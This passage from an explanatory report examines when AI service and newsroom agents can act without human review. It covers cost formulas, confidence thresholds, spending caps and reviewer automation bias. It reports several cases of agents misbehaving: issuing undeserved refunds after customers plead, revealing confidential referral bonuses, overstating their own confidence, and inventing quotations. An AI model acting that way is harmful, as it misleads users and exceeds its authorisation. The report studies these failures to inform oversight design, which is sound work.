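An agent can also give a customer a true answer that the customer should not have received. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) gives the example of a scheme that pays people for inviting friends. An invited friend contacts support, and the agent's lookup tool shows the bonus that the inviter will get. If the agent tells the friend the amount, the answer is correct but breaks the scheme's disclosure rules. A model that checks answers only against the records would approve it. To catch the error, the model must also be given the rules and told which of the two people is asking.

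According to Banerjee and colleagues, the 2025 benchmark CRMArena-Pro includes scenarios with confidential data and scores agents separately on whether they refuse to reveal it. Its other scores mainly reflect whether the agent found the right information and answered correctly, so the benchmark provides less evidence about unauthorised actions.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines rule-breaking more broadly. An agent fails if it cancels something the customer didn't ask to cancel, refunds more than the customer paid, or opens an account for someone who gives only a name. It also fails if it makes an exception because the customer pleads or threatens to complain. Refusing a cancellation the policy forbids counts as correct. A customer who talks an agent into an undeserved refund will probably leave happy, so a company that relies on satisfaction scores would record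 the failure as a success.

Knowing when to hand a conversation over is harder to test. The original benchmark gave agents a tool for transferring the customer to a person, but its database check is a poor measure of how well they use it. If the records should stay unchanged, a sensible handoff and a needless one produce the same database.

Sierra reports that when customers in the banking tasks grew frustrated, GPT-5.5 searched again for the bank's rules on passing them to a person, while weaker models kept to their original plan and stopped searching. This suggests that better models miss fewer handoffs, but Sierra gives no rate. A company would have to measure its own, counting both the customers the agent kept too long and those it transferred without good reason.

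### From tests to live service desks

These percentages are benchmark results, and the error rate of a working service desk could be higher or lower. The benchmarks contain many awkward requests by design, whereas most of a shop's customers may ask simple questions, such as where their parcel is. But real customers are harder to understand than simulated ones. Shi and colleagues found that the simulated customer made serious mistakes in only 4 of 194 conversations, but they acknowledge that it doesn't reproduce the unclear or ungrammatical way many people write.

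Vendors calculate their resolution rates from live contacts, which have no known correct answers to check the agent's replies against. For the shop with 1,000 customers, changing only the counting method raised the rate from 40% to 74%, so a vendor's rate is only an advertising claim unless the vendor explains how it was counted.

A company can get a better estimate by copying the benchmark's method. It could take 100 past requests for which experienced staff agree on the right outcome, run the agent on each one four times against a copy of the database, and compare the resulting records with the agreed outcome. The repeated runs would show which requests always fail and which fail only sometimes. Staff would still need to read some of the conversations to check whether the agent left out notices or revealed private information.

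The Independent Singapore's *Nearly 8 in 10 Singapore consumers ditch AI agents* reports a survey by Twilio, which sells customer communication software, on how customers react when an AI agent fails them. The headline is misleading because the 78% appears to include the 21% who carried on despite the problem, along with the 34% who switched to a human agent, the 18% who gave up and the 5% who turned away from the brand. A company that measures containment would count the 18% as contained because they never reached a human agent.

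Gartner surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March 2026. Only 7% had used a chatbot or digital assistant in their latest contact with a company, although 49% would have been willing to use one if the company had provided it (Gibson, 2026, *Customers are not forgiving of chatbots after a negative experience*). Gartner blames the gap on bad experiences. That may be partly right, but the wording of the question suggests that many companies had not offered a chatbot.

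In one survey, only 27% of customers said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. Many of those experiences probably involved older, rule-based chatbots, which made up most of those Parloa tested, and people don't always do what they say they will. Still, if a company releases an unreliable agent and plans to improve it later, the customers it failed may not come back to try the better version. In the same survey, 87% called access to a human agent essential when a company uses generative AI for customer service.

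## When is it reasonable to let an agent act without review?

An organisation can reasonably let an agent act without review if it has tested the agent enough to know that review would cost more than the harm it would prevent. That harm depends on how serious the agent's errors are as well as how often they happen, so an agent that gets one delivery question in 20 wrong can meet this condition, while one that makes one false accusation in every 2,000 crime reports probably can't.

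### Which errors matter most

An error rate gives a clumsy sentence the same weight as a false accusation. How much a mistake matters depends on how badly it hurts someone, whether anyone can undo it, whether the affected person is likely to notice, and how many people it reaches. The table ranks common errors by these criteria, worst first.

| Error | Harm | Can anyone undo it? | Will the affected person notice? | Reach |
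|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fabricated or misattributed claim that accuses a named person | Severe | No, a correction won't reach every reader | Usually, but only after release | Every reader |
| Disclosure of private data | Slight to severe | No | Often not, because someone else received the data | Usually one person |
| An invented or outdated policy | Moderate | Partly, if the company can trace the customers | Rarely, because the answer sounds right | Every customer who asks |
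| An omission that changes the meaning | Slight to moderate | Partly, with a correction | Rarely | Every reader |
| An unauthorised action, such as a £400 refund | Up to the sum paid | Sometimes | Perhaps, but a customer who gains won't complain | One customer, unless others copy the trick |
| A missed handoff | Slight to moderate | Usually, if staff call back | At once | One customer at a time |
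| Clumsy wording | Slight | Yes | Yes | Every reader |

The order is a judgement, and individual cases may not fit it. For example, a leaked address is a nuisance to most people but a danger to someone hiding from a violent former partner.

Complaints are a poor guide to this ranking because customers don't report errors they don't notice. A customer who is wrongly told that she is too late to return her kettle will probably keep it, while one who can't reach a person knows it and may complain. Wrong answers about returns can therefore be far more common than failures to reach a person and still produce fewer complaints.

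A rare error can also do more harm than a frequent one. Suppose an agent writes 10,000 articles. One in ten contains a clumsy sentence, which costs the publisher perhaps $2 in lost goodwill, and a single article falsely accuses someone of a crime, which costs $50,000. The clumsy sentences cost $2,000 altogether, so the accusation does 25 times as much damage. An editor who halved the error rate by fixing clumsy sentences would reduce the total cost by only about 2%.

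People can easily overestimate what can be undone. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for fully reversing an agent's action: someone has a complete record of the prior state, the agent or its operator can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. A published article or an answer to a customer fails the third condition as soon as someone reads it. A mistaken refund usually fails the second, because the shop needs the customer to send the money back.

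Waghmare and Sufi rated the reversibility of 536 agent software tools on a five-level scale. Sufi then reviewed a sample of the draft ratings with suggestions from an AI system and moved 67 of 148 tools to a higher level, meaning harder to undo. If the people who designed the scale revise their own ratings that often, a company should test the undo procedure before relying on it.

### When review pays for itself

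Four quantities decide whether prior review is worth its cost:

- p is the chance that an output contains the error in question.
- r is the catch rate, the share of those errors that the reviewer stops.
- L is the loss from one error that gets through.
- c is the cost of reviewing one output, including the cost of the delay.

Without review, the expected loss per output is p × L. With review, the organisation pays c every time and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is c + p × (1 − r) × L. Review is the cheaper choice when

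p × r × L > c

or, put as a break-even error rate, when p > c / (r × L).

Suppose an agent tells customers when their parcels will arrive. A wrong answer costs $40 in repeat calls and lost goodwill, a check costs $3, and the reviewer catches 70% of errors. Review then breaks even when the agent is wrong about 11% of the time (3 / (0.7 × 40)). If the agent is wrong only 5% of the time, reviewing 1,000 answers costs $3,000 and prevents 35 errors that would have cost $1,400. The company would do better to skip the review and spend the money on correcting errors.

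For a news report that names a suspect, suppose a false accusation costs $50,000, a check costs $15, and the reviewer again catches 70%. The break-even rate is then 15 / (0.7 × 50,000), or about 0.04%, which is roughly one report in 2,300.

Here p is the chance of a false accusation, which is much lower than the chance of any error but may still be too high. Russell and colleagues found a 41% hallucination rate in AI-labelled newspaper articles. At that rate, if one in 500 of the faulty articles falsely accused someone, about 0.08% of all articles would contain a false accusation, which is twice the break-even rate.

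All the figures in these two cases are invented, but the conclusions hold even if the figures change substantially. If the reviewer caught only 30% of errors, the break-even rate would rise to 25% for the delivery answer and 0.1% for the crime report. If a false accusation cost $5,000 instead of $50,000, the break-even rate for the crime report would be 0.4% at the reviewer's original catch rate. A publisher would still need very strong evidence before it stopped reviewing crime reports.

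*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves a similar rule for a reviewer who is always right. The cheapest policy is then to pass a case to a person whenever the agent's chance of being right falls below 1 − c/L, which is 92.5% for the delivery answer. If the reviewer catches only 70% of errors, the threshold drops to 89.3%, so a company that assumes its reviewers are perfect will send them too many cases.

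Reviewers can also introduce errors into correct work, which neither formula accounts for. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) simulates this for an environmental monitoring system that was right 92.7% of the time on its own. Passing its riskier cases to a reviewer who was right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy to 91.3%, while a reviewer who was right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%. Review can therefore lower accuracy when the agent is more accurate than the reviewer, even if the reviewer's time is free.

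### Where the rule can mislead

A company that launches a new agent doesn't know the agent's error rate, p, and can't learn it from benchmark scores or a vendor's resolution rate. The cautious approach is to assume the highest error rate that the company's own tests can't rule out, and to keep reviewing the agent's work until that figure falls below the break-even rate.

The rule also treats each error as a separate event, although one mistake about policy can repeat across thousands of chats. Suppose the shop's returns page is out of date and 3,000 customers read the agent's wrong answer before anyone corrects it. At $40 each, the company loses $120,000. Checking every reply would have cost $9,000. Having a manager check the text the agent relies on might cost $100, and with the same 70% catch rate, that check pays for itself if the chance that the text is wrong is above about 0.1%. The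 company should apply the rule to the shared source as well as to each reply, because no single reply looks worth checking.

The firm may also leave out losses that fall on other people. If an agent wrongly refuses a £40 refund and the customer gives up, the shop keeps £40. In the shop's accounts, L is zero or negative, so review would never seem worth its cost. The same goes for a publisher whose story wrongly names a man who can't afford to sue. L should include what the customer or the named person loses, even if the firm never has to pay for it. A manager who has to cut costs has little reason to count that loss, which is one argument for regulation.

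An agent with a low average loss can still have a small chance of causing a disaster. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for deciding how much review an agent needs, in which an organisation can set a limit on the chance of a specified severe event as well as a target for overall reliability. A publisher could then reject an agent that makes few mistakes overall but occasionally invents a criminal conviction, even if the expected loss looks acceptable.

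If p is the same for every output, the rule implies reviewing either all of them or none. In practice, some requests are much riskier than others, and a company that can identify the riskier ones can review only those.

### Letting the agent act only when it is confident

Under selective release, the agent acts when a confidence score passes a threshold and otherwise defers to a person. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this approach to a 1970 paper by Chow, who worked out when a classifier should decline to decide because a wrong decision would be worse than no decision.

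In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) measured how much work such a threshold can safely automate. They gave 10,705 questions to a small Google model, Gemma 2 with two billion parameters. Nearly all the questions asked for a fact from a supplied passage. After each answer, a simple classifier used the model's internal state to estimate the chance that the answer was correct. The first two columns of the table come from their results, and the other two follow from them.

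| Answers released without review | Error rate among released answers | Wrong answers released per 1,000 questions | Answers sent to a person per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19% | 190 | 0 |
| 85.5% | 10% | 86 | 145 |
| 62.1% | 5% | 31 | 379 |
| 38.2% | 3% | 11 | 618 |

Each further cut in the error rate takes more review than the last. About 104 of the first 145 answers that the threshold holds back are wrong, compared with about 54 of the next 234 and only about 20 of the 239 after that.

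Under the cost rule, with the figures for the delivery answer, review is worthwhile only if more than 11% of a batch is wrong. The first two batches exceed that threshold (72% and 23%) but the third does not (8%), so the company should release about 62% of the answers without review. With the figures for the crime report, even the answers in the bottom row are far too risky to release without review.

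*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports a better model, which was wrong on 7.3% of 1,218 test questions. The error rate was 2.6% among the 80% of answers in which the model was most confident, and the most confident 35% contained no errors.

These results depend on new questions resembling those used to set the threshold. When Alves and Vermeersch tried their classifier on six new sets of questions, they could release only 20.7% of the answers at a 5% error rate, compared with 62.1% before. They had also used the correct answers to choose a new threshold, and a company wouldn't have those answers when customers first ask about a new product.

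#### Why asking the agent isn't enough

The simplest confidence score is the agent's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. In the same test, this score was nearly useless. No threshold on it produced a batch of answers with an error rate of 10% or less, and the model gave only eight different scores across all 10,705 answers. Larger models may well give more accurate estimates.

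A company that lets an agent send only some answers without review needs confidence scores that are higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Calibration doesn't guarantee this. Scores are calibrated if, for example, answers scored at 80% are right 80% of the time. A model that is right 81% of the time and scores every answer at 81% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the company choose which answers to check. If the only problem is that scores are consistently too high or too low, the company can correct them afterwards using a sample of checked answers.

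Agents' confidence scores are often too high. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded at 22% of their tasks. Telling the agent to look for bugs in the work gave the best-calibrated estimates. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that stated confidence was consistently higher than the actual success rate, but the scores were still somewhat useful for ranking cases.

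Having a model answer and then check its own answer helps on some tasks and hardly at all on others. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), self-checking cut one model's error rate on science questions from 36.9% to 27.1% when it answered only the 80% of questions it was surest about. On questions built around popular misconceptions, the rate fell only from 44.4% to 39.5%, and a simpler score based on word probabilities did better. Self-checking may therefore be less useful in news work, where a false claim may be one that many people already believe.

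Newer systems differ considerably in how well their stated confidence predicts whether they are right. Chatrath and colleagues at Scale AI, which sells AI training data and evaluation, tested 16 systems on 750 questions about hospital records. GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. The researchers then looked for confidence thresholds for passing cases to a human reviewer that would raise the combined accuracy of agent and reviewer to at least 76%. GPT-5.4 had to pass on 39.2% of cases, but Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values, and it could reach the target only by sending every case to the reviewer.

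Those percentages are based on an untested assumption that reviewers get 90% of the cases right. They still show why a company should compare agents on how much review they need as well as on accuracy.

Leaving the agent to decide when to ask for help is riskier than setting a threshold in software. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models make predictions, for example about hotel cancellations and loan approvals, and then choose whether to act or pass the case on. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. They also differed in caution. GPT-5-mini tended to act once its chance of being right was slightly above 50%, while GPT-5-nano, from the same company, usually held back until the chance reached about 91%.

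Instructions did not always help much. When researchers told the models that a wrong action was four times as bad as asking a person, the share of correct decisions about when to ask rose from 65% to 76% for GPT-5-mini, but only from 62% to 64% for Qwen3.5-9B. When the models could also reason at greater length, the shares were 87% and 79%. A company that changes models without retesting may find that its agent acts without asking much more often.

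Training can make an agent's confidence scores more accurate. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded small agents in text-based environments for accurately predicting their own results. The agents learned to predict which tasks they would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail. That might be enough for many service desks, since agents' failures depend strongly on the type of request.

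#### Selective release at a live service desk

Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, describe a working example at the technology company T-Tech. They removed human review in stages:

1. The company recorded how its staff handled cases and trained a model on the records.
2. The model suggested each step, and staff accepted or corrected every critical one, such as sending a message or closing a chat.
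3. A second model learned from those decisions to predict whether staff would accept a step. The agent carried out critical steps that scored above a threshold, but a person still approved the end of each case.
4. The agent completed cases alone if its steps scored highly enough, and passed the rest to staff.

The agent eventually handled 45% of sessions from start to finish. Staff time per customer fell by 39% compared with fully human service, and blind ratings showed no significant drop in the quality of the solutions. If the figures for one type of issue got worse, the software switched automation off for that type and went back to asking staff.

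The threshold is based on what staff would accept, which isn't quite the same as what is correct. Staff rejected about half of the messages the model suggested during the second stage, compared with 8% of its transfers to another department. Yet 37% of all rejections were due to personal preference or optional steps. Staff can also accept a wrong suggestion, and the second model would then learn to approve the same mistake.

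### How much testing justifies removing review?

After n random checks without an error, a company can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n, but it can't conclude that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean checks in a row is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Researchers use this "rule of three" to put an upper limit on the risk of side effects that never appeared in a drug trial.

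For the delivery answer, 28 checks with no errors would show that the error rate is below the 11% break-even rate. For the crime report, the publisher would need 7,000 such checks. Showing that an error rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. A newsroom that reviews 50 AI drafts a day would need 600 days to do that many. A service desk with 10,000 conversations a week would have enough to review in three weeks, but reviewing them at $3 each would cost $90,000.

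If the company finds one error in 30,000 checks, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 1.6 in 10,000. To get back below 1 in 10,000, the company needs roughly 47,000 checks in total, with no second error.

The earlier result of no errors in the most confident 35% of answers is less impressive by this standard. That group contained 427 answers, so the true error rate could be as high as 0.7%. Even that figure is too low if someone chooses the cut-off after seeing where the errors begin. Chatrath and colleagues avoid this by choosing the cut-off on one half of the cases and testing it on the other. GLM-5.2 scored 76.2% on the second half, just above the 76% target, but failed because its true reliability could have been as low as 72.5%.

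The rule of three also assumes that the checkers recognise every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers who see a claim of "no adverse events" to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. If checkers catch only 70% of errors, the number of checks needed rises from 30,000 to about 43,000. Even that many checks would prove very little if the checkers read news drafts without their sources.

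A clean record on one topic doesn't show that an agent is reliable on another. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug researchers can apply the same rule to age groups or sexes, using the number of patients in each group. If 300 of an agent's 30,000 clean conversations were about warranties, we can conclude only that its error rate on warranties is no higher than 1%. Asking the same question 100 times doesn't count as 100 checks either, since the agent may have memorized one answer. The record has to be built again whenever the model or policy changes.

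*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* describes how T-Tech tested an agent that answers questions about its referral scheme. Before launch, the company decided to accept critical errors in up to 5% of the conversation segments that its quality assessors reviewed. The assessors found such errors in 0.7% of 722 segments, and the true rate was probably between 0.3% and 1.6%. In a separate comparison, they found errors of any severity in 9.3% of the agent's conversations and 25.9% of those handled by the rule-based bot it replaced.

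The agent easily passed the company's test, but the 5% limit needs as much scrutiny as the result. If review costs $3 and catches 70% of critical errors, skipping it at a 5% error rate makes sense only if each error costs less than about $86. At 1.6%, the most pessimistic reading of the result, that threshold rises to about $270. A mistake about a referral bonus may well cost less than that, but a mistake about a blocked bank card might not.

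### Limits that can replace prior review

Review reduces harm by catching errors, but an organisation can also limit the damage an error does or make some errors impossible. Either approach can be cheaper than checking each output, especially when the errors are too rare to measure.

**Spending caps** are the simplest example. Under the cost rule, a person should review any payment above L = c / (p × r). If 2% of refunds are wrong (p), a check costs $3 (c) and the reviewer catches 70% of mistakes (r), review saves more than it costs for refunds above about $214. The payment system has to enforce the cap, because an agent can ignore or misread a limit in its instructions. It should also cap the daily total, or a customer who finds a way to trick the agent could collect $200 repeatedly.

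Reversible actions are safer to leave to an agent, but the agent can't be trusted to tell which ones they are. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should act on one task, but a single changed detail in the other means it should stop or ask. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 of the 17 models scored below 50%. Some agents noticed the problem only after causing damage. For example, when asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one, they cancelled the flight before discovering that no suitable seat was available.

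A better booking tool could prevent this by holding the new seat before it gives up the old one. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that better models or instructions can't reduce the harm from a mistaken action that nobody can reverse. Developers have to change the tools, for example by adding a way to undo an action or by leaving the irreversible step until last.

Requiring approval for every action that is hard to undo can bring back much of the work the agent was supposed to save. Waghmare and Sufi applied their safeguard to recordings of 1,209 harmless agent runs and found that it would have required 1,904 approvals, about 1.6 per run. A company would probably need to combine the safeguard with spending caps so that staff don't have to approve every small refund.

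**Approved answers** move the review to an earlier stage. A manager checks the wording of the returns policy once, and the agent chooses which text to send without rewriting it. The agent can't invent a policy this way, but it can still choose the wrong text, and the text can go out of date. *LoMASA* (2026) applies a similar idea to a sales assistant that prepares quotes. Ordinary program code handles all the numbers, so the language model can't make up a price. T-Tech instead gives its referral agent tools that can read customer records but not change them, so the agent can't pay a bonus to the wrong person, though it can still give bad advice.

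**Delayed release** gives someone time to stop an action that they couldn't reverse later. A shop can immediately confirm that it has received a customer's refund request, then send the money that evening after software has checked for duplicate payments and unusual amounts. If an action can be undone only for a limited time, *POLAR* (2026), a system for checking service agents' actions, treats it as reversible until the limit passes and irreversible afterwards. The delay is useful only if a person or software checks the action before the delay ends. The wording of the reply also matters, because a customer who reads that her money is on its way may spend it before evening.

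These limits offer little protection when a story names a suspect. A spending cap doesn't apply, and approved wording can't supply the facts of a new case. Holding the story for an hour helps only if an editor reads it during that hour, which means a person is again reviewing it before publication. A publisher that doesn't want to pay for such reviews can keep the agent away from these stories, as Redazione Zero does by barring its system from covering crime and the courts.

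## Do human reviewers catch the mistakes?

Human reviewers catch some mistakes but miss many, especially when errors are rare, time is short or they can't see the source. The cost examples above assumed a 70% catch rate, but experiments suggest that people who trust a machine can catch far fewer.

### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, causes two kinds of mistake. In a commission error, a person follows the machine despite contrary evidence, as when an editor approves a made-up quotation with the council minutes open beside her. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the machine gave no warning, as when she skims a paragraph that the fact-checking agent didn't flag.

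Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how readily people accept a chatbot's wrong answers. In three experiments, they gave 1,372 participants seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer and a right one that takes some thought. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and confidently explain the tempting wrong answer to the rest.

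In the first experiment, participants without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was right and only 31.5% when it was wrong. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its advice 79.8% of the time. They were also more confident in their answers than those without it (77% against 65%), although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong.

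The 79.8% figure overstates the assistant's influence. People working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, and anyone who would have chosen the tempting answer anyway counts as having followed the advice. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, though it probably understates the effect on those who consulted the assistant, since participants didn't consult it on nearly half of the puzzles.

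The other two experiments tested what makes people better or worse at rejecting bad advice. A limit of 30 seconds per puzzle hardly changed how often participants followed wrong advice, but it left them less able to work out the right answer. Across all three experiments, participants who received wrong advice rejected it and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, but only 6.2% of the time under time pressure.

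Participants who earned money for right answers and learned immediately whether each answer was correct rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed good advice slightly more often, so they had not simply become suspicious of all advice. The experiment combined payment and feedback, so it can't show which one made the difference.

Shaw told PsyPost, in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, that the experiments were not "a complete map of AI use in the wild". The participants had no source to check the answers against, and finding faults wasn't their job. An editor should have a source and be looking for faults, so she may catch well over 20% of mistakes. The experiments are better evidence that a fluent wrong answer can make people less accurate but more certain.

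### Rare errors are easier to miss

As an agent improves, its reviewers have fewer errors to find, and they may miss a larger share of them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, showed that people become much less accurate at finding things in images when those things seldom appear. They gave looking for knives in luggage and tumours in mammograms as examples. Untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% or fewer of images, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

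The miss rate can be even higher for very rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

*Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* gives the usual explanation, that people who rarely find anything stop looking sooner. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, adds that they also raise fewer false alarms, which suggests that they want stronger evidence before they report a target. An editor who has approved 200 clean drafts may therefore read less of the next one and need a more obvious fault before she stops it.

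Knowing about the problem doesn't seem to fix it. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* explains that people have little voluntary control over their tendency to miss rare things, even when they know the search is important. It suggests that rarity may account for about half of the cancers that breast screening misses, so professional training doesn't remove the effect either.

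Reading a draft is different from searching an image, so these miss rates don't apply directly to editors. But if editors also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, a publisher pays more for each error caught. Suppose an agent gets 10% of its drafts wrong, and an editor catches 70% of the errors at $3 per check. Each error caught costs about $43. If a better agent gets only 1% wrong and the editor's catch rate falls to 40%, fewer errors reach readers (0.6% of drafts instead of 3%), but each error caught costs $750. By the cost rule, that is still cheap if the error is a false accusation.

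### Green's objection and the reply

Requiring human oversight may do harm if people can't provide it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents on government use of algorithms, including laws, official guidance and manuals. Many allow an agency to use an algorithm for serious decisions as long as a person oversees it or has the final say. Green argues that most research shows people can't do what these policies expect of them.

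People sometimes trust an algorithm too much. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. People can also make a decision worse by overruling the algorithm. US judges often rejected an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations from the system don't reliably fix these problems. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people more willing to accept wrong recommendations.

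Green also argues that oversight rules make flawed systems look safe. An agency can adopt a poor algorithm because a person will supervise it, then blame that person when something goes wrong. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a score predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. The court relied on judges' discretion and required the score to come with a list of warnings. Green says this guidance was conflicting, because the court praised such scores as accurate but also warned that they could be wrong or biased.

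A newsroom could make the same mistake. A manager might buy a cheap writing agent, give one editor 60 drafts a day and tell readers that a person reviews everything. When the agent invents a quotation, the manager can blame the editor for missing it, although nobody could properly check that many drafts in a day.

Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. These are harder to check than most of what news and service agents produce. An editor can look for the mayor's quotation in the minutes, and a shop employee can look up the price of a kettle. Green's objection is more serious for matters of judgement, such as whether a story leaves out something important. He also cites one more encouraging study, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a screening tool's errors.

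*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that oversight works when the overseer meets four conditions. The table shows how they apply to an editor and to an employee who approves refunds.

| Condition | Editor | Employee approving refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change or reject the draft | He can refuse the payment |
| Epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the case and the system | She has the source and knows the agent's usual mistakes | He can see the order, the policy and the conversation |
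| Self-control | She is alert enough to read properly | He isn't rushing through a queue that he can't finish |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to find errors | He wants to pay the right amount, not just clear the queue |

The conditions explain how review can fail even when a company has formally assigned a reviewer. An experienced editor who hasn't seen the minutes lacks knowledge of the case, and a junior employee who needs a manager's permission to refuse a refund lacks power. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that employers can also influence motivation by designing jobs so that reviewers can see their contribution matters.

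This only partly answers Green, because it explains what good oversight requires but doesn't show that many organisations provide it. Green wants governments to keep human oversight rather than let algorithms decide alone. But before an agency uses an algorithm, he wants it to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and he wants the public to approve the plan. A publisher or a shop could adopt the first requirement by testing its reviewers before relying on them.

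### Three Norwegian newsrooms

Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, asked three news organisations what human checking costs them. None had measured how long its checks take. Trattner discloses that he directs a research centre that receives funding from two of them, the media group Schibsted and its newspaper Bergens Tidende, and that he was preparing a grant application with the third, Fjell-Ljom.

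VG, Norway's largest newspaper and also part of Schibsted, publishes about 200 new articles a day. For each one, an AI model suggests a headline, search terms and other details, and a second model checks the suggestions before a journalist sees them. In October 2026, the second model rejected about one in six attempts across all the newsrooms that use the system. A journalist then checks the suggestions that pass, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

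The rejection rate doesn't measure the share of bad suggestions that the checker caught. The checker may have stopped nearly every bad suggestion, or it may have rejected many good ones and let bad ones through. To find out, VG's journalists would have to assess a sample of both rejected and accepted suggestions without knowing which had been rejected.

At Bergens Tidende, reporters publish 15 to 20 of their own stories a day. The newspaper doesn't currently let AI write them, but AI does write a short version of each finished story. The reporter checks it, followed by an editor. The newspaper's development editor gave Trattner these estimates:

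| Task | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Reporter writes the short version by hand | 3 to 5 minutes |
| Reporter checks the AI version | A few seconds to 2 minutes |
| Editor checks it as well | 1 to 2 minutes |

If the estimates are right, the reporter saves one to five minutes per story, or 15 to 100 minutes a day for the whole newspaper. The editor's time doesn't reduce that saving if an editor would also read a summary written by a person.

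The development editor also guessed that one in ten of the newspaper's summaries needs a fix. The usual problem is clumsy grammar or a missed main point. He reported "almost never hallucinations" and knew of no critical mistake that the newspaper had published this way. However, reporters can count only the faults they notice. If they catch 70%, about 14% of summaries actually need a fix.

An employee in Schibsted's AI unit told Trattner that hallucinations were "surprisingly common", but she was talking about AI-generated content in general. Trattner can't tell whether Bergens Tidende does better because its task is narrower or because its reporters know the story.

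Checking seems to take longer when the checker didn't do the original work. Trattner cites a survey by the software company Workday of 3,200 employees who use AI at large companies. Correcting and redoing AI work took up nearly 40% of the time AI had saved them. These are the employees' own estimates and concern longer documents than a news summary, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Bergens Tidende's checks are quick because the reporter already knows the material, which isn't the case when an AI agent does the reporting. If an agent turns council minutes into a story, an editor has to read the minutes before she can judge the draft. Similarly, a customer service employee who has just spoken to a customer can check an AI summary of the call in seconds, but someone approving a refund proposed by an AI agent must first read the conversation and look up the order.

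Fjell-Ljom, a small newspaper in Røros, had more trouble with hallucinations. When it asked a model to summarise the minutes of a meeting, the summary several times contained quotations, although the minutes had none (Vold 2026, *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen*). The content of the quotations was not exactly wrong, but nobody had said the words. Having the model check the quotations in its own answer reduced the problem. People at Fjell-Ljom still make the final decision on anything that requires journalistic judgement or where a mistake would be serious.

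Vold admits that the newspaper has no systematic tests to repeat when a model or instruction changes, so nobody knows how much the extra step helps. Other Norwegian newsrooms have had worse results. The country's press council censured the online newspaper Nettavisen for publishing a quotation that an AI tool had invented, according to Journalisten's *Norsk tidning fälls för AI-genererat citat* (2026).

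### Adding a model checker

VG's arrangement is an example of layered checking, in which a model checks the output before a person does. If a share e of outputs contains an error, the model catches a share m of those errors and the person catches a share h of what remains, the share of outputs that still contain an error is

e × (1 − m) × (1 − h)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts contain an error. The model checker catches 60% of the faulty drafts, which leaves 40. An editor who catches 70% of those leaves 12, or 1.2% of all drafts, while an editor who catches only 30% leaves 28. Both results assume that someone corrects or drops each rejected draft without introducing a new error.

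| Who checks | Faulty drafts left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 |
| Model checker only | 40 |
| Editor only, catching 70% | 30 |
| Model checker, then an editor who catches 70% | 12 |
| Model checker, then an editor who catches 30% | 28 |

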